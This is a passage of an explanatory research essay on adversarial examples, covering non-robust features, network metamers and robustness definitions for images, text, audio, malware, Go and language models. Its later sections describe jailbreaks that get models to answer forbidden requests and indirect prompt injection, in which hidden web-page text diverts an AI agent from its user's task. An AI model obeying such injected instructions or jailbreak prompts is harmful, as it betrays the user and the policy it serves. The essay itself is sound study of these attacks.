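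In one version, the target labels were random, so the new network could learn almost nothing from the visible animal. In the other, every class had a fixed wrong label, for instance "dog" for every cat. A network that learned only from visible shapes would label real cats as dogs and get almost every test picture wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
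| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained on perturbed images of cats labelled "dog" still recognised many real dogs, whereas random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of dogs.

This would also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs can pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

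### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh objected that some visible information might leak into the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues report that he obtained a small amount of test accuracy this way from the set with random labels. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed wrong labels, because a model relying on the visible features in that set would give wrong answers on the test.

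Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. Their experiment shows that these features exist and that networks can use them, but not that every attack exploits them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. Li and colleagues used a second kind of picture from Ilyas and colleagues' work, made by adjusting an image until a network's internal response to it matches the response to a given photograph. The pictures should contain mainly robust features if that network was adversarially trained, and mainly non-robust features if it was trained in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues trained networks on both sets of pictures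 using ordinary training with labels and three self-supervised methods, in which the network learns from unlabelled pictures, for instance by filling in hidden patches.

Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures to trigger a chosen label.

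The comparison fits only in part, because nobody planted the patterns in the ordinary test photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used, and the patterns still predicted the labels. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which favours that training method. They found that adversarial examples made for networks trained with one method rarely work on networks trained with another, so each method may have its own non-robust features.

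The two studies therefore disagree more about whether predicting labels under one training method makes a feature "real" than about whether the patterns predict labels. Li and colleagues' other finding is more damaging to the original work. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust-feature pictures produces a robust network, but Li and colleagues found that most of that robustness disappeared under other training methods, and that it was limited under AutoAttack even when training used labels.

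Features that only machines use may also be more closely related to human ones than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts of a data set from small patterns that are meaningless on their own but occur alongside features people use. For example, if a faint texture usually accompanies fur, a network that relies on the texture is using a clue related to one that people can see.

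### Ignoring what people see

Jacobsen and colleagues studied the opposite mismatch, in which a network ignores things that people consider essential. Some invariance is unavoidable because an ImageNet classifier reduces about 150,000 pixel values to 1,000 class scores. The researchers wanted to know whether the classifier discards only irrelevant details.

In "Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability", Jacobsen et al. built a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, 1,000 of which are class scores. The rest are not used for classification. They combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures was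 29.5%, within the range of the standard networks they compared it with. They also used a gradient search to find similar pictures for a standard network.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the problem to the usual training loss, which gives a network no reason to learn more clues once it can predict the label from those it has found. The paper demonstrates this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that reveals the correct label. An ordinary network made no errors on these images, but got 73.8% of digits wrong when the pixel was missing. It had become invariant to the shape of the digits and, as a result, extremely sensitive to one pixel.

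Their remedy adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the unused numbers. The main network learns to prevent this by moving all information about the label into its class scores. In the one-pixel test, this training reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%, so a large part of the problem remained.

### Metamers of a network

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. *MAME*, a study of how to find metamers with human feedback, applies this definition to both people and models. In the classic human example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the three types of colour receptor in the eye.

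Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them:

1. Record a network's internal activity at a chosen layer for a natural photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the activity at that layer nearly matches.
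3. Check that the match is far closer than between random pairs of photographs, and that the network still outputs "dog".
4. Ask people to assign the picture to one of 16 categories.

If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the dog in the metamer. Requiring them to find the metamer indistinguishable from the photograph would be too strict for a network trained only to name objects.

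People recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from deeper layers and was close to chance for those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. All ten standard image networks in the first two experiments showed this pattern. Self-supervised networks gave similar results, so training with labels isn't the cause. Metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were no easier to recognise.

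Other networks usually couldn't recognise these late metamers either, and the metamers that were hard for networks were the same ones that were hard for people. Much of each network's invariance is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading by showing that metamers matched to several networks at once can be recognisable even when they come from late layers, presumably because they can't depend on the quirks of a single network.

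This complicates the grid, which has only one machine partition and one human partition. Networks share enough features for attacks to transfer between them, but they also group pictures differently from one another.

A search from random noise finds only some of a network's metamers, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for invariances without gradients and finds different ones. For ordinary networks, the pictures it finds for late layers lie further from the original photograph than metamers do, but other networks recognise them much more often. The noise-like metamers show that a network classifies some unrecognisable pictures as dogs, but not what share of the pictures in its "dog" cell people would recognise.

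People might have quirks too, but nobody can run this search on a person. Feather and colleagues doubt that the results reflect a general property of recognition systems, because changes to training and design made the networks' quirks much weaker. This shows that a system can have fewer quirks, but we still don't know how many quirks people have.

### Whether robustness brings human invariances

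Perfect robustness and perfect metamers are separate requirements. Feather and colleagues express this with sets of pictures around a reference photograph:

- **Robustness:** every picture that people can't distinguish from the reference gets the same label from the network.
- **Recognisable metamers:** every picture that the network can't distinguish from the reference gets the same label from people.

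A network that labels everything "dog" meets the first requirement for any photograph of a dog but fails the second. A network that outputs its input unchanged meets the second requirement, because a photograph's only metamer is then the photograph itself, but it does not recognise anything.

Adversarial training pursues a version of the first requirement that replaces human vision with a norm. In a simple model with two Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against L2 attacks gives the classifier a measure of distance that blends L2 distance with one derived from the data. Such training teaches the network to ignore changes that are small under the norm, and any resemblance to human invariances is a by-product.

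Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But metamers generated from the networks' late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant).

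They also compared two modified versions of the same network that appeared equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other began with a simulation of the brain's first visual area. The first had much more recognisable metamers. This comparison is less secure than it looks, because the robustness of the second kind of network may be overestimated. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop seven networks of that kind from their study because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly.

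### Robust classifiers against people

A controversial stimulus is a picture generated to make two models disagree, so that people's answers can show which model is more like them. *Controversial stimuli* points out that an ordinary adversarial example doesn't allow this comparison if it fools both models.

Reznik and colleagues built 1,008 pictures to make pairs of classifiers disagree, drawing the pairs from four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each picture, they assigned the two classifiers different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They generated the picture with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, and used a search program to adjust the list until each classifier gave its assigned label a high probability. The generator helped to ensure that the pictures contained object-like forms. In earlier experiments that adjusted pixels directly,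 pictures built to make two robust models disagree were often unrecognisable.

The pictures covered eight classes. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, choosing between the two labels and stating how confident they were.

| Predictor of one person's answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on pictures built to split them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures built to split others | 64.6–72.0% |
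| 17 further robust classifiers, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the pictures in the first row | 85.0–86.8% |

The two classifiers targeted by a picture always give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. If one scores 70% on their shared pictures, the other must score 30%. The average over the four therefore had to be about 50%, whatever people answered, so the first row isn't evidence that the classifiers were guessing.

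When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged as one of the classifiers does, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so one classifier could still have won. With real people, the split between two classifiers was never more uneven than 42% to 58%, and no split differed significantly from even. Participants' uncertainty doesn't explain this, because the classifiers still scored only 48.0% to 52.6% on answers that people marked as certain.

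So each of the four has regions where it confidently gives one answer and people mostly give another. Because the search targeted such regions, the result doesn't measure how common they are.

The 17 further classifiers are the fairer comparison, because nobody had built the pictures against them. They agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). They agreed with one another on only 67.2% of pictures, about as often as they agreed with people. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that each network has its own quirks. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because pictures that split some robust classifiers are probably hard for similar ones, and nobody searched for pictures that would be hard for people.

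The more robust classifiers were not closer to human perception. But all 17 were adversarially trained, with robust accuracies between 38.8% and 61.4% at 4/255, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training helped. The earlier work with digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does. According to Reznik and colleagues, when researchers compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained models.

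They also stress that the classifiers didn't fail at what their training required. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and these pictures could be at any distance from them.

### Partial alignment

Other experiments have found that robust networks share some human sensitivities. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks changed what people saw, and Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training improved their metrics' agreement with human judgments. These results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues, because two partitions can agree over large regions and have different borders elsewhere.

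Hoak and colleagues asked whether more human-like models are harder to attack. They compared the robust accuracy of 118 models with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour and also tests them on distorted pictures.

Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and had no significant effect at the larger two. Average performance on the engineering tests, such as recognising low-contrast pictures, explained up to 27%.

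Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages. Hoak and colleagues describe these as measures of texture preference, but several score how often a model goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, so it is unclear which preference accompanies robustness. They used budgets of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, to keep ordinary models from all scoring zero. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, a few high correlations could arise by chance, so the strongest ones need to be confirmed on other models.

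### Whose partition should count

One can object that the two partitions do not have equal standing, because people invented the categories "cat" and "dog" and labelled the training pictures. If "cat" means what people call a cat, then a network that labels picture B "dog" has failed at the task, even if it had a sensible basis for that label.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that the network was never given the full task. Its training rewarded correct labels on ordinary photographs, and to a classifier the presence of ears is "no more natural" than any other equally predictive feature. In the grid, ordinary photographs are all type A or D. Both partitions fit every label on these photographs, so the network cannot learn from the labels which partition to use for B. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" and argue that designers who want robust,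 interpretable models have to build human preferences into training explicitly.

This explains how the network came to rely on the pattern, but it doesn't make the network's answer to B correct. A feature can predict the label in ordinary photographs and stop predicting it once someone manipulates the feature. Suppose a laboratory test determines whether a mole is cancerous, and a network detects cancer from a faint texture that no doctor can see. On ordinary photographs, the network may be right where doctors are wrong, and its invariances would then be better than theirs. If an attacker adds the texture to a photograph of a healthy mole, the network reports cancer, which is wrong by the laboratory test regardless of what anyone sees in the picture.

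The same test would count against a doctor who was fooled by signs of cancer painted on healthy skin. With a standard like this, neither partition is right by definition, and researchers can measure how often each system is wrong. No such test exists for picture B. Researchers could keep the original photograph's label or ask people what B shows. Either rule makes the network's "dog" a mistake, but neither follows from the network's training labels.

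## The definition in text, sound, software and games

Outside images, attackers often can't hide their changes or don't need to. The definition of an adversarial example then needs a different condition from the one that a viewer notices no change. This affects both the perceptual circle, which depends on that viewer, and the labelling circle, which depends on people's answers being correct by definition.

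| Domain | Condition on the attack | What settles the right answer | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The meaning stays the same | The writer's rating for originals, readers for altered texts | Parts of both circles |
| Sound | The change is too quiet to hear | What the speaker said | The perceptual circle |
| Malware | The program still does its harm | What the program does | Neither circle |
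| Go | The moves are legal | The rules of the game | Neither circle, but people remain the yardstick |
| Language models | None | A policy, as a judge applies it | The labelling circle, if a model judges itself |

### Text: keeping the meaning

A reader can always see that two different sentences differ, so text has no equivalent of the panda's invisible noise. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful attack as a change that fools the model and meets whichever of four kinds of constraint the attacker's purpose requires. The paper illustrates each constraint with a change that violates it, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar, and a string of typos changes too many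 characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has tampered with the line.

The constraint on meaning is supposed to keep the correct label the same, and it usually does. But if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label even though the meaning stays the same.

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier gives a wrong answer. They asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, but many readers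 would also judge the altered review to be negative.

They then tightened the first attack's similarity limits until people generally agreed that it kept the meaning, and added a grammar checker. These are the results for three collections of reviews:

| Reviews | Meaning score, before | Meaning score, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
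| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Much of the attack's original success therefore depended on changes that the stricter limits exclude. The limits rely on automatic scores and probably also exclude some harmless synonyms, so the last column may understate how vulnerable the classifiers are. The remaining attacks include clear machine errors, such as one in which changing "film" to "films" in a negative review made the classifier label it positive.

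*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, in which 378 people read reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the original label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

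People suspected computer involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. These rates give a d′, which measures sensitivity separately from caution, of about 1.05. Morris and colleagues' judges told altered texts from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, which gives a similar d′ of about 1.0 if they favoured neither answer. With the stricter limits, accuracy fell to 58.8%, or a d′ of about 0.4.

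Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of altered words had no measurable effect on how often people kept the original label. This count is the closest equivalent in text to the L0 norm, but changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The annotation guide in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) gives the example of replacing "destroy" with "save", which reads naturally but changes the meaning entirely.

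Later results depend heavily on the attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of one team's altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have required drastic changes. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), a language model wrote the altered texts, and four evaluators rated them as slightly more natural than the originals. The evaluators labelled them only 2 or 3 percentage points less accurately than the originals. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that people can write such examples too.

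Labelling is only partly circular in these studies because a review's label usually comes from its writer's rating. A reader who misjudges an original review is therefore wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on readers. But no writer has rated the altered version. Dyrmishi and colleagues count an attack as failed when readers give the altered review a new label, so their rule always treats the new label as a sign that the text was damaged, never as a reader's mistake.

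The circularity of the perceptual definition remains in a different form. If the label depends only on the meaning, readers who agree that the meaning is unchanged should give the same answer, almost by definition. But readers don't always agree about meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators who judged whether altered texts kept their meaning reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

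### Sound: hiding below the hearing threshold

Sound can be changed in ways that people can't perceive. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. For example, most people can easily hear a 1,100-hertz tone at 30 decibels in a silent room, but not while a 1,000-hertz tone plays at 70 decibels. Masking extends further above the loud sound's frequency than below it, and continues for a fraction of a second after the loud sound stops.

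MP3 compression uses auditory masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners won't miss, and an attacker can use the same calculation to add sounds they won't notice. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, measures the energy at each frequency, and computes a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that stays below the threshold in every window but makes a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong words. The perturbation can therefore be louder during loud speech but must be almost silent in pauses.

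Such a threshold comes from experiments in which people listened for tones and noises, so it doesn't depend on what they think a recording says. But it only estimates what typical listeners can hear. Only a listening test with the altered recordings can confirm that people miss the change, and the result may vary with the listeners' hearing, the loudspeakers and the volume.

For speech, the correct transcript is what the speaker said, which a script can establish. A listener who mishears a word is wrong, so the definition is no longer circular in how it sets the correct label. It is still circular about perception. If the only perturbations allowed were those that the audio masks perfectly, listeners would be robust to them by construction, just as viewers are to differences between pictures that they can't tell apart in any test.

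### Malware: checking what the program does

Malware detectors classify program files as harmful or harmless. An attacker can add bytes that the program never runs, or replace instructions with different ones that do the same thing. Henderson and colleagues use malware as their example of a task where the correct output is known no matter how the file is disguised.

To check an attack on a malware detector, a tester can run the original and altered files on an isolated computer and compare what they do, such as which files they delete and which addresses they contact. If the altered file crashes on opening, the attacker has broken the malware, and a detector that classifies it as harmless may be right. The broken file is like an image altered so that its correct label has changed, except that the tester can identify it without asking a person to judge it.

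Whether a file is malicious depends on what it does when run, so a security analyst who inspects an altered malicious file and declares it safe has made a mistake, whether or not the analyst noticed the alteration. Researchers could measure how often analysts make this mistake, just as they do for detection software. People still have to decide which actions count as harmful, since a help desk and a thief can use the same remote-control program. Running the program is also an incomplete check, because it may behave well during the test and attack a week later.

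### Go: a person of ordinary skill

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The rules determine who wins, regardless of either player's opinion. An attack is a way of playing that makes a strong program lose, since the attacker has no original position to perturb.

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. Researchers nevertheless trained an adversary that beat one version in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tried three defences and found new attacks that defeated each. One of these defences was nine rounds of adversarial training, after which a new adversary won 81% of games, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power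 used to train the defended program.

To say what a robust program would look like, they define "human-robustness". A system S is human-robust in an environment E if no outside observer could improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person. More precisely, there must be no points at which

- an omniscient observer could ask a person of ordinary skill to decide in place of S, and
- that person, without hindsight, would "consistently and intentionally produce a substantially better outcome".

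"Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it describes a person who has normal knowledge of a field and is not a genius. Without the observer, the person would have to guess when a superhuman program was about to blunder. The observer chooses the moment but doesn't reveal the right move. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes beginners who make a good move for a bad reason. In Go, a substantially better outcome means winning a game that S would have lost.

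The definition refers to one environment at a time because a contrived opponent could defeat any program. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that always beats S but resigns as soon as it detects a person making a move. A person could then improve on S, however good S was, so no machine would be human-robust in every environment. For Go, they limit E to opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power and that can query the program's network.

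By this standard all their defended programs fail, because an amateur could avoid the losing blunders "virtually 100% of the time". Against the ring attacks, a player only needs to capture the small group inside the ring first. This claim isn't circular, because games between amateurs and the adversaries could prove it wrong. But a person of ordinary skill passes the test almost automatically, since a substitute with the same skill would rarely do consistently better. The definition covers machine failures that people would avoid, but not weaknesses that all people share.

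Tseng and colleagues also apply the definition to pictures and say that image classifiers are "probably not human-robust". For pictures, "a better outcome" means a more accurate label, which again raises the question of who decides the right label.

### Language models: breaking a stated policy

Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. It can be a long story or a string of gibberish, because it doesn't have to resemble an original or escape anyone's notice. The attack's success depends only on the reply. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which a judge finds that the reply breaks the policy.

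Researchers draw that line in different places. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete, clear and on-topic answer to the malicious question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rates replies from 1 to 5 and counts scores of 3 or more as harmful, including incomplete instructions with warnings attached. It also counts instructions that wouldn't work, because it rates the model's willingness to comply. An incomplete answer can therefore count as a success under the second rule but not the first. For this and similar reasons, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published success rates often don't support the comparisons people draw from them.

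People can't read every reply, so another language model usually acts as the judge. Reported agreement between these judges and people varies widely. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared its main judge with two raters who didn't know the judge's verdicts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people whether replies violated particular written rules. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had an automated grader judge each reply five times and compared the results with one person's labels.

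| Study | Comparisons | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, grader unanimous | 80 | 79% | – |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, grader split | 341 | 56% | 0.01 |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an even more pessimistic result. It used 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five attacks, and found that four judge models were right only 57% of the time on average (the paper gives 53% elsewhere). But people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The low figure therefore applies to difficult replies, while the high figures in the table probably include many easy ones.

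Replies that are hard to judge matter most when an attack searches for them. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 independent tries is over 99.99%. In that case the attack has fooled the judge rather than the model, much as an attack on a perceptual metric exploits the metric's mistakes. Researchers can't apply a standard correction, because some judges overcount successes and others undercount them. The main judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* counted too many, and the grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counted too few.

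The definition avoids the perceptual circle because it has no condition about noticing. The labelling circle appears only if the same party gives the answer and judges it. For example, a help-desk worker who must follow a written policy can be talked into breaking it, and a colleague who reads the transcript can identify the violation. If the worker's own opinion determined what counted as a violation, the worker could never break the policy.

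A language model that judges its own replies is in the same position as that worker. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* used one of the attacked models to judge whether replies contained invented claims. To check whether the model was biased towards its own replies, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of two people. The verdicts matched about as well on its own replies as on another model's.

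## When an attacker needs people not to notice

A claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without one, such a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights.

For images, researchers usually required that people not notice the attacker's changes. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the original reason for keeping perturbations within a small Lp norm. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a randomly drawn picture and may add a perturbation up to a fixed size. Gilmer and colleagues counted these papers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial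 Example Research* and asked whether any real attacker is bound by such rules.

### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules and looked for a realistic case of each:

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that people can't tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
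| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to people | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing case, software looks for streams that match the paid broadcast. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. At the guarded entrance, a camera looks for people banned from the area. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. A disguise therefore doesn't have to resemble its wearer, but it does have to pass for a real face. Without guards, the attacker could wear anything that fooled the camera.

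Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case that requires an indistinguishable change and found none. They acknowledge that subtlety often helps an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and takes longer to discover. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one or start from a different picture.

Other researchers had suggested altering a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, or a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. Someone may review the camera's photograph, and a bank teller may compare the cheque with the payment. They would find the wrong number even if they couldn't see the alteration.

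The argument relies on no one having found an example, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their own cases as rough sketches. A single convincing case would refute the claim that none exists, though it wouldn't show that such attacks are common.

### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

Writers who say that an attack must go unnoticed may mean that nobody can see a difference between the input and the original, which matters only if someone has the original to compare. They may instead mean that nobody finds the input suspicious, which people judge from the input alone and from what they expect such inputs to look like. They may also mean only that nobody is looking at the input.

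An attack can meet one of these requirements without the others. A sign covered in graffiti looks different from a clean one but may not arouse suspicion. An altered picture of static can be indistinguishable from the original but still look very odd in a holiday album. If an attack targets a camera that nobody monitors, it doesn't matter whether the image looks altered or suspicious.

Showing people two portraits side by side, as Xu and colleagues did, measures whether they can see a difference. Showing them one picture at a time comes closer to measuring whether a picture makes them suspicious. Finding out whether anyone is looking requires knowing how the system is run, including how many inputs a person checks and how soon.

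Where the original is available, software can also make the comparison, and it will find a change of one grey level in one pixel. Hiding a change from people therefore protects an attacker only against checks made by eye. The software check works only on files that should be identical, though, because resizing or resaving a picture also changes its pixels.

Borji goes further and argues that there is "no point in assuming imperceptibility", because nobody can monitor the inputs of a system that runs at scale, such as one that verifies millions of faces. That is true of many automated systems, but people are sometimes present for reasons other than monitoring inputs, as at the guarded entrance.

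### A stop sign, an upload and a web page

Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Few passers-by could say exactly what the sign looked like yesterday, so the altered sign doesn't need to be indistinguishable from the original. An inconspicuous change would help the attack last, since someone may report a badly defaced sign, but the attack only has to last until a car arrives. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over is easier than altering it subtly and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

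A person who posts a forbidden picture on a moderated site wants others to recognise what it shows, so alterations to the picture can be obvious as long as the content stays recognisable. Hiding the alterations gains the poster little, because users who object will report the picture for its content. The poster mainly needs the picture to reach its audience before a moderator looks at it. Gilmer and colleagues note that user reports may make a weak classifier tolerable, and that a site could ban an account after its first blocked upload, which would leave the attacker few attempts. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, advises designers to worry first about crowds of internet trolls trying "all sorts of stupid things".

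The third case involves an AI agent, a program that reads web pages and acts for its user, for example by comparing prices or filling in forms. A page can contain text that the agent reads but the user's browser doesn't display. If that text contains instructions meant to divert the agent from its task, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

The page looks the same on the user's screen with or without the hidden text, so the change is zero under every pixel norm and meets the strictest standard of indistinguishability. But the hidden text adds whole sentences to the agent's input. In the panda example, a person and a network responded differently to the same picture, whereas here the user and the agent receive different inputs. The user's failure to notice the text is therefore not evidence about human perception. A person given the agent's version of the page would see the extra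 text at once.

The attacker may be able to leave the instructions in plain view if the user is doing something else while the agent works. Even if the attacker hides them, a user who checks each purchase before the agent makes it can see their effect and stop a wrong one. Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on what the user asked it to do, much as a jailbreak's success depends on a stated policy.

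### The case for small budgets

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well, but defend them as a precise test. Researchers can state exactly what a defence promises and try to refute it, and a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and add that nobody can formally define the similarity in meaning that researchers would ideally test. Goodfellow co-wrote both the review by Gilmer and colleagues and the paper by Carlini and colleagues, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

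The core of the defence is a matter of logic. Let A be the set of changes within the budget and B the set of changes that a real attacker can make. If B contains everything in A, then

robust accuracy against B ≤ robust accuracy against A

because the real attacker can use any change in A. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scores 0% at 8/255 must also score 0% against someone who knows the network and can send it any image file. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone can see the changes.

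A norm-budget test covers a real attacker only if the budget includes every change that attacker can make, and sometimes it doesn't. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the budget is both too weak and too strong, because it forbids changes that real attackers make and also gives the attacker complete control of the input. Someone standing beside a stop sign, for example, can't set every pixel in a car's camera image. The standard tests also assume that the attacker knows everything about the model. A person with a few upload attempts knows much less, so a model can fail the test and still withstand that person's attacks, although Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on a defence's design staying secret. The budget must also be small enough to preserve the correct label, and 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures.

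Passing a test limited to small perturbations proves much less than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues examined the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken at its L∞ budget of 0.3. They ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, so each picture still clearly showed the original digit. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which produced an error after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of how the model worked.

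The argument therefore justifies rejecting a model that fails, but not ranking models by their scores. If one model scores 75% within the budget and another 60%, these figures are only upper limits on how the two would do against a less restricted attacker, and the second could do better than the first.

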